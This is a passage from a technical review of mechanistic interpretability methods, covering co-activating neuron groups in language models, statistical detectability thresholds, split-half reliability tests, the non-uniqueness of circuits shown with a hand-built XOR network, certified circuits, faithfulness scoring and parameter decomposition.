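The group for "an" has six neurons in six layers, which together contain 86,016 MLP neurons. It passed on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended in the article "an". Since that count includes only successes, Shilov and colleagues also drew 8,000 prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the group passed on them.

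| Neurons removed from the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Six random neurons | Close to 0 |
| The six neurons of the group | 4.99 |
| All except four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the group and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but without the group it predicts "crucial". On a sample of prompts where the group passed, removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference, because the others could compensate. Other groups are less redundant. In one that copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

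At least one group passed on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. The share falls to 8.7% if a single group has to pass in at least four layers at once, and to 3.3% if it has to pass in at least twelve. With groups of at most 16 neurons, the one-layer share is 6.7%. A passing group only partly explains a prompt, because the attention heads and all the other layers keep working normally.

A prompt counts if any group passes in any of several sets of layers, so there are many ways for it to count. To test how much this matters, Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups within each layer, keeping every group's size and layers the same. In a smaller run on one million prompts, the shuffled groups covered 2.9% of held-out prompts and the real ones covered 9.9%. Some shuffled groups probably passed because one influential neuron was enough. The difference is good evidence that it matters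 which neurons are grouped together, at least for the one-layer figure. The researchers don't give a shuffled baseline for four or twelve layers.

In the same run, activity alone was a poor way to choose neurons. When Shilov and colleagues ignored the gradient and used only activity, the groups covered only 2.5% to 2.7% of prompts, slightly less than the shuffled groups.

### Thousands of groups but no single partition

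The groups at each resolution are disjoint, but groups pooled across resolutions overlap, and no single resolution covers more than 5.7% of prompts. The collection is therefore closer to a dictionary of small mechanisms than to a division of the model into parts. Shilov and colleagues note that a neuron may belong to several mechanisms, and that a disjoint partition can separate neurons that work together. A single modularity score or Kesten–Stigum number can't describe this collection.

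At resolution 256 alone, 5,281 groups passed on at least ten prompts each. The first 30 layers have n = 430,080 MLP neurons, so the number of groups is well above √n, which is about 656. With that many groups, the Kesten–Stigum threshold no longer limits fast methods, even in a block model.

These groups also have much stronger signals than the weak ones that detectability thresholds concern. An average neuron is among its layer's top five on one prompt in 2,867, so two average neurons in different layers should both be in their layers' top five on about 1.2 of ten million prompts by chance. To reach a z-score of 256, they would have to do so on about 280. (This calculation and the next are this report's own and assume that chance counts follow a Poisson distribution.) A threshold is more relevant to the looser groups that this method discards.

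Most groups have quite narrow functions. A language model sorted the 5,281 groups by function and put 42% under common phrases such as "each other" and 20% under suppressing a particular word. Only 3% concerned grammar, but those applied to 15% of the prompts that the sorted groups covered. Shilov and colleagues warn that some of these labels may be wrong or too broad.

### What more prompts can and cannot fix

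Researchers can measure a co-occurrence graph again by running the same model on new prompts. They can't do this with the weights, because a trained network has only one set, and retraining it from a different start produces neurons that don't correspond one to one with the old ones. To test groups found in the weights, they have to rely on held-out edges, which *Post-selection inference with a single realization of a network* requires to be independent.

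More prompts reduce the sampling noise. For two average neurons in different layers, the cut-offs that Shilov and colleagues used have these effects:

| Prompts | Shared prompts expected by chance | Shared prompts needed for a link | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.12 | 5 | 41 |
| 10 million | 1.2 | 11 | 9 |
| 100 million | 12 | 41 | 3.4 |

If two neurons appear together r times as often as chance predicts, their z-score is about (r − 1) times the square root of the expected count. The z-score therefore grows with the square root of the number of prompts.

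The detectability threshold changes in the same way. Gong, Huang and Li (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Community Detection in Contextual Multi-Layer Stochastic Block Models*, proved that if several independent sparse graphs contain the same two groups, their Kesten–Stigum numbers add up. In the earlier example with ten edges per node and 60% of edges inside the groups, dλ² is 0.4, so nobody can find the groups from one graph. Three such graphs give 1.2, and a fast algorithm can then find them. With L graphs, the condition is

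L × dλ² > 1

so the weakest detectable λ falls as 1/√L. With 100 graphs, it is enough for 51.6% of the edges to fall inside the groups. Three copies of one weight matrix would add nothing, because they aren't independent.

How the graphs are combined also matters. In *Enhanced detectability of community structure in multilayer networks through layer aggregation*, Taylor, Shai and colleagues (2015) added graphs with the same two groups and kept only the pairs whose total exceeded a cut-off. With many graphs and a good cut-off, the smallest detectable difference between the groups' edge rates was about 25% larger than with the full totals, equivalent to needing 57% more graphs. A bad cut-off made detection much worse. *Computational and Statistical Thresholds in Multi-layer Stochastic Block Models* (2023) reports that the signal grows in proportion to the number of graphs only if one knows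 how to combine them. For example, if two groups are strongly linked on code but rarely linked on ordinary prose, adding the two graphs could hide the pattern.

Extra data helps less with finding groups of neurons that are rarely used. *Super-resolution community detection for layer-aggregated multilayer networks* (2016) studies small groups that are present in only T of L graphs on n nodes. Adding up all the graphs reveals such a group if its size exceeds a constant times √(nL)/T. If each of 10,000 batches of prompts gives one graph, a group that appears in only 100 of them is no easier to find in the sum than in a single graph that contains it. Choosing prompts that activate the group would help more than adding random ones.

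Adding prompts also can't remove a bias in the comparison with chance. Suppose two neurons matter only on prompts from mathematical pages, which make up a quarter of the total, and are unrelated within those pages. They still appear together four times as often as their overall frequencies predict. For average neurons, this falls short of the cut-off with ten million prompts but would produce a link with 100 million. As in the correlation graphs of attention heads, a shared input can look like a direct relationship. Comparing neurons only within the same type of text would reduce this problem.

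The block-model theorems also require independent links, and these aren't independent because each prompt adds one to the counts of all 11,175 pairs among its 150 neurons. Eleven nearly identical prompts could be enough to link 150 average neurons with one another. The number of distinct prompts is therefore a better guide to the amount of evidence than the number of links.

### Split-half tests

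Because neuron activity can be measured on many prompts, a researcher can test whether groups are recoverable by dividing the prompts at random into two halves, building a graph from each, clustering both without further tuning, and comparing the groups. Sampling noise differs between the halves, so groups that appear in both are unlikely to be caused by that noise.

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) used a test of this kind on circuits in models that grade text. It randomly split the prompts in half ten times and compared the 100 strongest connections from each half. On two open-ended grading tasks, the overlap was above the level expected by chance, which was below 7%, in all four models with complete results.

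Each half has only half the data, so the agreement between halves understates how reliable the full measurement is. If r is the correlation between two sets of link strengths, the Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of the full data as

2r / (1 + r)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) applied the Spearman–Brown formula to measurements of how irrelevant context changes language models' answers. On one benchmark, the halves correlated at 0.73 on average, which the formula corrects to 0.84. The formula applies to correlations between scores, so it can't correct a measure of agreement between two partitions.

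Shilov and colleagues report that their groups cover 10.2% of the prompts used to find them and 10.3% of new ones, so the groups keep working on new text. But they don't report a split-half test, and another ten million prompts might produce different groups that work equally well. The missing test is more important because they also found the method sensitive to the data used to build the graph.

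Even perfect agreement between the halves wouldn't rule out smooth variation, as with held-out edges. Both halves also have the same mix of topics, so building one graph from Wikipedia and the other from mathematical pages would be a harder test. However, a real group might fail it because its neurons are rarely active on one of the sources.

### Groups compared with human skills

The Goodfire study named its groups' functions only after finding them. In *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025) started from 53 named skills, such as working memory, planning and empathy. They use "module" to mean a whole weight matrix, such as the one that computes an attention layer's queries.

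Bhandari and colleagues asked ChatGPT 3.5 which skills were required by each question in a sample of up to 100 from each of 174 multiple-choice datasets. They then pruned Llama 2 and two related models separately for each dataset, deleting the weights that mattered least. A matrix counted as important for a dataset if many of its weights survived and the model's accuracy changed little. They combined the two sets of results to link skills to matrices, and used these links to build one network of skills and another of matrices. They ran the Louvain algorithm 100 times on the network of matrices and combined the results, which reduces the effect of the algorithm's randomness but not of noise in the data.

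The groups of skills did not match the four categories that cognitive scientists use: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The adjusted Rand index stayed between −0.05 and 0.08 for all models and amounts of pruning, which is close to chance.

The communities of matrices differed in their skills, with p-values below 0.05, but this is weak evidence because the algorithm grouped the matrices by the skills they shared. A fairer test would use half of the datasets to find the communities and the other half to compare their skills.

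Bhandari and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the community associated with the skills a dataset required. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning randomly chosen matrices did, but accuracy was not significantly different, and fine-tuning all the matrices worked best. Each random matrix was of the same type as the one it replaced and only one or two layers away, so if neighbouring layers share a skill, the comparison could miss a benefit from fine-tuning the right community.

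The negative result doesn't contradict the Goodfire study. The group for "an" contains one of the 14,336 neurons in each of its layers, so it is too small to appear in a network whose nodes are whole matrices.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) measured how much different tasks rely on the same neurons and found that the tasks fall into four cognitive domains. Tasks in the same domain often use similar wording, so the study tested whether prompt similarity could explain the clusters and concluded that it did not. This check strengthens the evidence that models organise some skills in ways people would recognise. However, the study clustered tasks rather than neurons, and two tasks can share many neurons without those neurons forming a separate module.

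### Dividing all neurons into a few modules

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, looked for much larger groups in three Qwen2.5 models. They recorded the activity of every MLP neuron on 7,000 texts, then divided the neurons and the texts into the same number of groups and paired each neuron group with a text group. Their algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time to increase the average activity within the pairs, while keeping the groups from becoming too unequal. They chose the number of groups in advance (5, 10, 15 or 20), and every neuron has to join exactly one group.

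In the largest model, with ten groups, the average activity within the pairs was 0.70 standard deviations above each neuron's own mean. By this report's calculation, the best division of a table of independent noise of the same size could reach at most about 0.13. Searching through many partitions therefore does not explain the pattern. But beating independent noise is weak evidence of modules, because texts on the same topic, such as programming, should activate many of the same neurons whether or not the model has modules.

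To test whether the groups carry useful information, Yu and colleagues used each group's average activity to predict which of seven categories a text belonged to, such as mathematics, translation or creative writing. With 15 groups in the largest model, a simple classifier was right on 82% of 1,400 held-out texts, compared with 14% for guessing. Groups from k-means clustering gave 79%, so most of this information doesn't depend on the new method.

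When the algorithm makes more groups, broad functions split into narrower ones. A programming module at ten groups became several at twenty, including one for analysing and debugging code. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a hierarchy of functions. It could also reflect gradual variation that the algorithm divides more finely as the number of groups increases.

The study compared its method only with other clustering algorithms. Predicting the categories from the same number of continuous activity patterns would show whether discrete groups add anything. The study also didn't remove any modules, so it shows which neurons are active on programming texts but not whether the model needs them to write programs.

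## Circuits: when several answers pass the same test

Goodfire's neuron groups overlap and have to affect the model's predictions, so they are more like circuits than like the disjoint groups of a block model. Applying a detectability threshold to circuits assumes there is one right circuit to recover. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively.

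### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1. For every possible circuit, they deleted everything outside it and checked whether the remaining network still computed XOR perfectly, and 85 circuits passed. For each one, they looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activations. They found about 536 readings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

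They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. A match was perfect if changing the neurons' activations always had the same effect as changing the corresponding values in the algorithm. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

A smaller network, built by hand for this report, shows how this can happen. It has inputs x and y and four hidden neurons:

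A = max(0, x + y)

B = max(0, x + y − 1)

C = max(0, x − y)

D = max(0, y − x)

The network answers 1 if A − 2B + C + D is above 1/2.

| x, y | A | B | C | D | A − 2B | C + D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If we keep only A and B, the network computes "x or y, but not both". If we keep only C and D, it computes "x without y, or y without x". Both circuits give the right answer on every input. They share no neurons, and each has two, so preferring the smaller circuit doesn't help us choose. Of the 16 subsets of the four neurons, six pass the test.

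In the experiments of Méloux and colleagues, the median number of explanations found by starting from circuits rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. No network had exactly one explanation. These counts are too low, because the search skipped the densest circuits and any interpretation that spreads one gate over several neurons.

They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which were small enough to search, contained 3,209 valid circuits. Joining any of these to all the earlier layers gives a valid circuit for the full network.

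### Too few constraints

In the XOR result, Méloux and colleagues got many answers because many circuits meet the criterion. They knew every weight exactly and tried every circuit, so neither noise nor computing time explains the result. This differs from the situation below a detectability threshold, where noise hides the one true partition, and from the information–computation gaps that Maleki, Sen and colleagues review in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), where the obstacle is computing time.

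One part of the threshold argument still applies. In a block model, exhaustive search succeeds once every partition with the right edge counts resembles the planted one. We can ask the same about circuits: do all those that pass the test resemble one another? The XOR network has 18 connections, so there are up to 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, ways to choose a circuit. But apart from small amounts of noise, XOR has only four inputs to get right. If coin tosses decided each circuit's four answers, one in 16 would pass, or about 16,000. The actual number is much lower, but we shouldn't expect four yes-or-no answers to single out one circuit among so many. (This calculation is this text's own.)

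By this reasoning, a more demanding task should leave fewer explanations. Méloux and colleagues found fewer when a network had to compute several logic gates at once, although the decline levelled off after four gates. But more demanding tests can't always narrow the explanations to one. The hand-built network contains two working circuits, and no additional inputs would rule out either.

Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that language models are very different from these toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models needs to explain why.

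### Comparing a circuit with random circuits

In an earlier study, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) tested whether published circuits have the properties that researchers ascribe to them. They examined two circuits that programmers had written into small transformers and four that researchers had discovered in trained ones. Under their three strict tests, a circuit should perform as well as the full model, removing it should leave nothing that helps with the task, and it should have no unnecessary edges.

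| Circuit | Performs like the model | Removal leaves nothing useful | No unnecessary edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two programmed circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (copying) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The later-year circuit could lose about half of its edges without becoming less faithful to the model, and the indirect-object circuit could lose about a fifth. Passing either of the first two tests is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because it means only that the test detected no difference.

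Shi and colleagues then compared the discovered circuits with random ones, which serve the same purpose as shuffled networks in tests for modules. Both GPT-2 Small circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This is strong evidence that the two discovered circuits aren't arbitrary, even though they failed the strict tests.

The same comparison can help show whether a circuit is unique. If only one circuit can perform the task, a random circuit should perform it about as often as it contains that one. In the hand-built network, a random subset of neurons contains both A and B with probability 4/16, but passes with probability 6/16. The difference comes from subsets that rely on C and D. Shi and colleagues plotted the two probabilities for the published circuits and found them broadly similar, though they matched more closely for the induction circuit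 than for the Python one.

### How much circuits depend on the prompts

A language model has too many possible circuits to test them all, so researchers estimate how much each edge matters on a set of prompts and keep the most important edges. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much the resulting circuit changes with the prompts. They used GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: identifying an indirect object, choosing a later year and making a verb agree with its subject.

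The overlap between two circuits is the number of edges in both, divided by the number in at least one. The error in the table is the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's.

| What changed | Average overlap | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts resampled from the same set | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts from the same source | 0.790 | 30% |
| Prompts paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

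Two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges at an overlap of 0.561, and about 89% at 0.799. The rows are not fully comparable, because the verb task had no paraphrased version. Resampling also changed the circuits more than new prompts did, which is puzzling because resampling is supposed to imitate drawing new prompts.

Part of this instability is ordinary noise. In GPT-2 Small, an edge's exact effect varied between prompts with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With the fast approximation that most researchers use, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the noise to about 5% of the mean for exact effects and 10% for the approximation, so edges with large effects should reliably stay in the circuit. But small errors can still move edges near the circuit's cut-off in or out.

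More prompts wouldn't settle disagreements that come from the method's settings. For the later-year task in one Llama model, one choice of settings gave a circuit of 28 edges with 19% error, and another gave a circuit of 10 edges with 20% error. The reported overlap implies that the two circuits share only three edges. This resembles the XOR result, where very different circuits did equally well, although neither Llama circuit reproduces the model perfectly.

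Méloux and colleagues separate the two problems. We would expect instability if several circuits fit equally well, but noise can also cause it. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled sets of prompts.

### What a certified circuit guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical guarantee against this kind of instability. Its procedure can use any circuit-discovery method. It deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the method on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. The procedure includes a neuron or edge in the circuit if it appears in more than a fraction τ of the runs, and excludes it if it is absent from more than a fraction τ. Otherwise the procedure abstains, which also leaves the neuron or edge out of the circuit.

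The guarantee covers the neurons and edges on which the procedure doesn't abstain. With 99.9% confidence, the decision about each of them survives any r edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example and

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For image models, the default settings are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, which give r = 1. Larger datasets allow more edits, up to 59 in the experiments.

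If we replace one example, the 60% of runs that delete the new example are the same as before. An edge that appeared in 95% of the runs therefore still appears in at least 95% − 40% = 55% of them. It keeps its majority but may fall below the 95% cut-off, and repeating the whole procedure would then drop it from the circuit. An edge on which the procedure abstained could also enter the circuit. By this argument, the guarantee is narrower than the introduction's statement that the circuit "provably remains unchanged".

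The guarantee also doesn't mean that a circuit is unique. In the hand-built network, a discovery method that always returned A and B would receive a certificate, and so would one that always returned C and D.

Certification produces smaller circuits. In GPT-2 Small, certified circuits needed 38% to 75% fewer edges than uncertified ones to reach full accuracy on three tasks. On ImageNet, certified circuits for individual classes reached 95% accuracy, compared with 83% for uncertified circuits and 78% for the full model. The ImageNet result is harder to interpret because Anani and colleagues tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that always answered with that class would score 100%. A circuit that is much more accurate than the full model behaves differently from it, so the circuit's accuracy is poor evidence that it explains the model's behaviour.

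### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Choosing between circuits also requires a score that ranks them correctly. The usual score, *faithfulness*, measures how little the model's output probabilities change when other signals replace everything outside the circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, compared pairs of equal-sized circuits and asked whether the more faithful one also gave the model's answer (or, for the later-year task, a correct answer) more often on new prompts. When it didn't, they called this a *recovery gap*.

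They ran four discovery methods on four tasks in pretrained language models. When they used signals from other prompts as replacements, the worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method. Choosing at random would be wrong about half the time, so the score is informative. The mistakes were also small, with a loss of between 0.9 and 2 percentage points on average. With only 100 test prompts, some of the mistakes could be due to chance.

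The mistakes were much worse when zeros replaced the missing signals. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues made many altered versions of the published later-year circuit, all of the same size. Faithfulness scores ranked the worse of two versions higher in 4.4% of pairs when signals from other prompts replaced the missing ones, but in 53.4% when zeros did. With zeros, each mistake meant a loss of 25.5 points on average.

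They attribute the gaps to the replacement signals, which make the circuit work under unusual conditions. To test this, they restored some of the original signals outside the circuits for 100 persistent mistakes. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, and it also worked on new prompts. The search tried up to 50 sets per case, so a useful control would be to run it on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it reverses them.

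The measure of the better circuit scores a circuit on whether it gives the right answers, so it can't distinguish two circuits that reach the same answers in different ways. The published circuit for Python documentation agreed with the full model only 34% of the time, and some automatically discovered circuits agreed slightly more often, so a published circuit is not always a reliable standard for judging new ones.

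### Splitting the weights into overlapping parts

All these methods choose among neurons, heads or edges that the architecture supplies. *Parameter decomposition* looks for parts of the weights instead. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the attribution-based version, reasoning that training writes a network's mechanisms into its weights, so one should look for them there. In the stochastic version, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, developed, each weight matrix W becomes a sum of simple pieces:

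W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), a later variant, describes each piece as reading one direction (v) from the layer's input and writing another (u) to its output. Pieces can overlap, since several can contribute to the same weight, and there can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns.

A small trained function estimates how important each piece is for each input, on a scale from 0 to 1. During training, the method scales each piece by a random factor between its estimated importance and 1. It requires the output to stay the same and penalises high importance, so only pieces that the network needs for an input should keep a high importance.

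Bushnaq and colleagues tested this on toy networks with known mechanisms. One compresses five features into two dimensions and reconstructs them, and another compresses 40 features into ten. The method found a matching piece for every feature, with an average cosine similarity of 1.000. A high score is easy to get in two dimensions, where the best match among 20 random directions would average about 0.98. The result in ten dimensions is much stronger evidence, because even 200 random directions would give only about 0.75. Both chance levels were calculated for this report. The lengths of the pieces were also right to within about 3%, whereas the attribution-based method had made them about 10% too short.

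In a harder example, a network with 50 neurons approximates 100 functions. Both methods split its input matrix into one piece per function, but the attribution-based method also split the output matrix into 100 parts, while the stochastic method treated it as a single mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues think the stochastic method's answer is right and that the earlier method differed because of a badly chosen setting, but they had been unsure of the answer beforehand. Even in a toy network, the "known" mechanism can be a matter of judgement. In networks with several layers, their results also depended on the random starting point.

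No one appears to have proved a recovery threshold for parameter decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues come closest, remarking that any penalty above zero should make the desired decomposition score best in an idealised case where there is no noise and unused mechanisms have no effect on the output. This leaves open whether training would find that decomposition and how weak a mechanism can be before the method misses it. In their experiments, too small a penalty made several pieces respond to the same function, while too large a one split the output matrix into too many parts. One could measure a threshold by planting mechanisms in toy networks and adding noise until the recovered pieces match the planted mechanisms no better than random pieces do.

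*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) applied the approach to small transformers, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a newer version to a language model with 67 million parameters. The newer version's test is stricter because the output must be preserved under even the most damaging combination of removals among the pieces that the method labels unimportant.

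Such a test can reduce the number of answers. In the hand-built network, it rejects the circuit of C and D, because removing B but not A makes the network wrong when both inputs are 1. The circuit of A and B passes whatever happens to C and D. But parameter decomposition assigns importance separately for each input, which can bring the ambiguity back. When x = 0 and y = 1, either A or D is enough to give the right answer, so choosing between them requires a further rule, such as preferring fewer parts overall.

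### Whether several answers are a problem

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that having several explanations is harmless as long as each one predicts the effects of interventions on the network. This view judges an explanation by its usefulness and doesn't require it to be the only one. We can test this view on the hand-built network. Suppose one researcher believes the network relies on A and B alone, and another believes it relies on C and D alone.

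| Intervention | Prediction from A and B | Prediction from C and D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A and B | Fails | Works | Works |
| Remove C and D | Works | Fails | Works |
| Remove only B | Fails when both inputs are 1 | Works | Fails when both inputs are 1 |

Both explanations passed the original test, but each wrongly predicts the result of at least one intervention. The reply is therefore right only if the explanations agree about every intervention that matters for the purpose at hand. Some of the 45,000 explanations of the XOR network may differ only in how they label a neuron, which could well be harmless. Similarly, even if the exact boundary of the community of heads in GPT-2 Small is uncertain, identifying the community still helps predict that freezing it will stop the model from copying.

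The results also depend on the kind of intervention. In experiments by Geng and colleagues, replacing signals with zeros often reversed the ranking of two circuits. Shi and colleagues instead replaced signals in GPT-2 Small with signals from altered prompts, and found that on two tasks, removing the whole model did less damage than removing the circuit. Researchers who claim that an explanation "predicts interventions" should therefore specify which parts they remove and what they replace them with.

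Having several circuits that pass the same test is most likely to cause trouble when someone wants to disable a behaviour. Shi and colleagues found that removing the published indirect-object circuit did not remove all the information relevant to the task. An engineer who found and deleted one circuit for a harmful behaviour could likewise leave another that still produces it. Checking whether the behaviour has stopped would reveal this, but only on the inputs the engineer thought to test.
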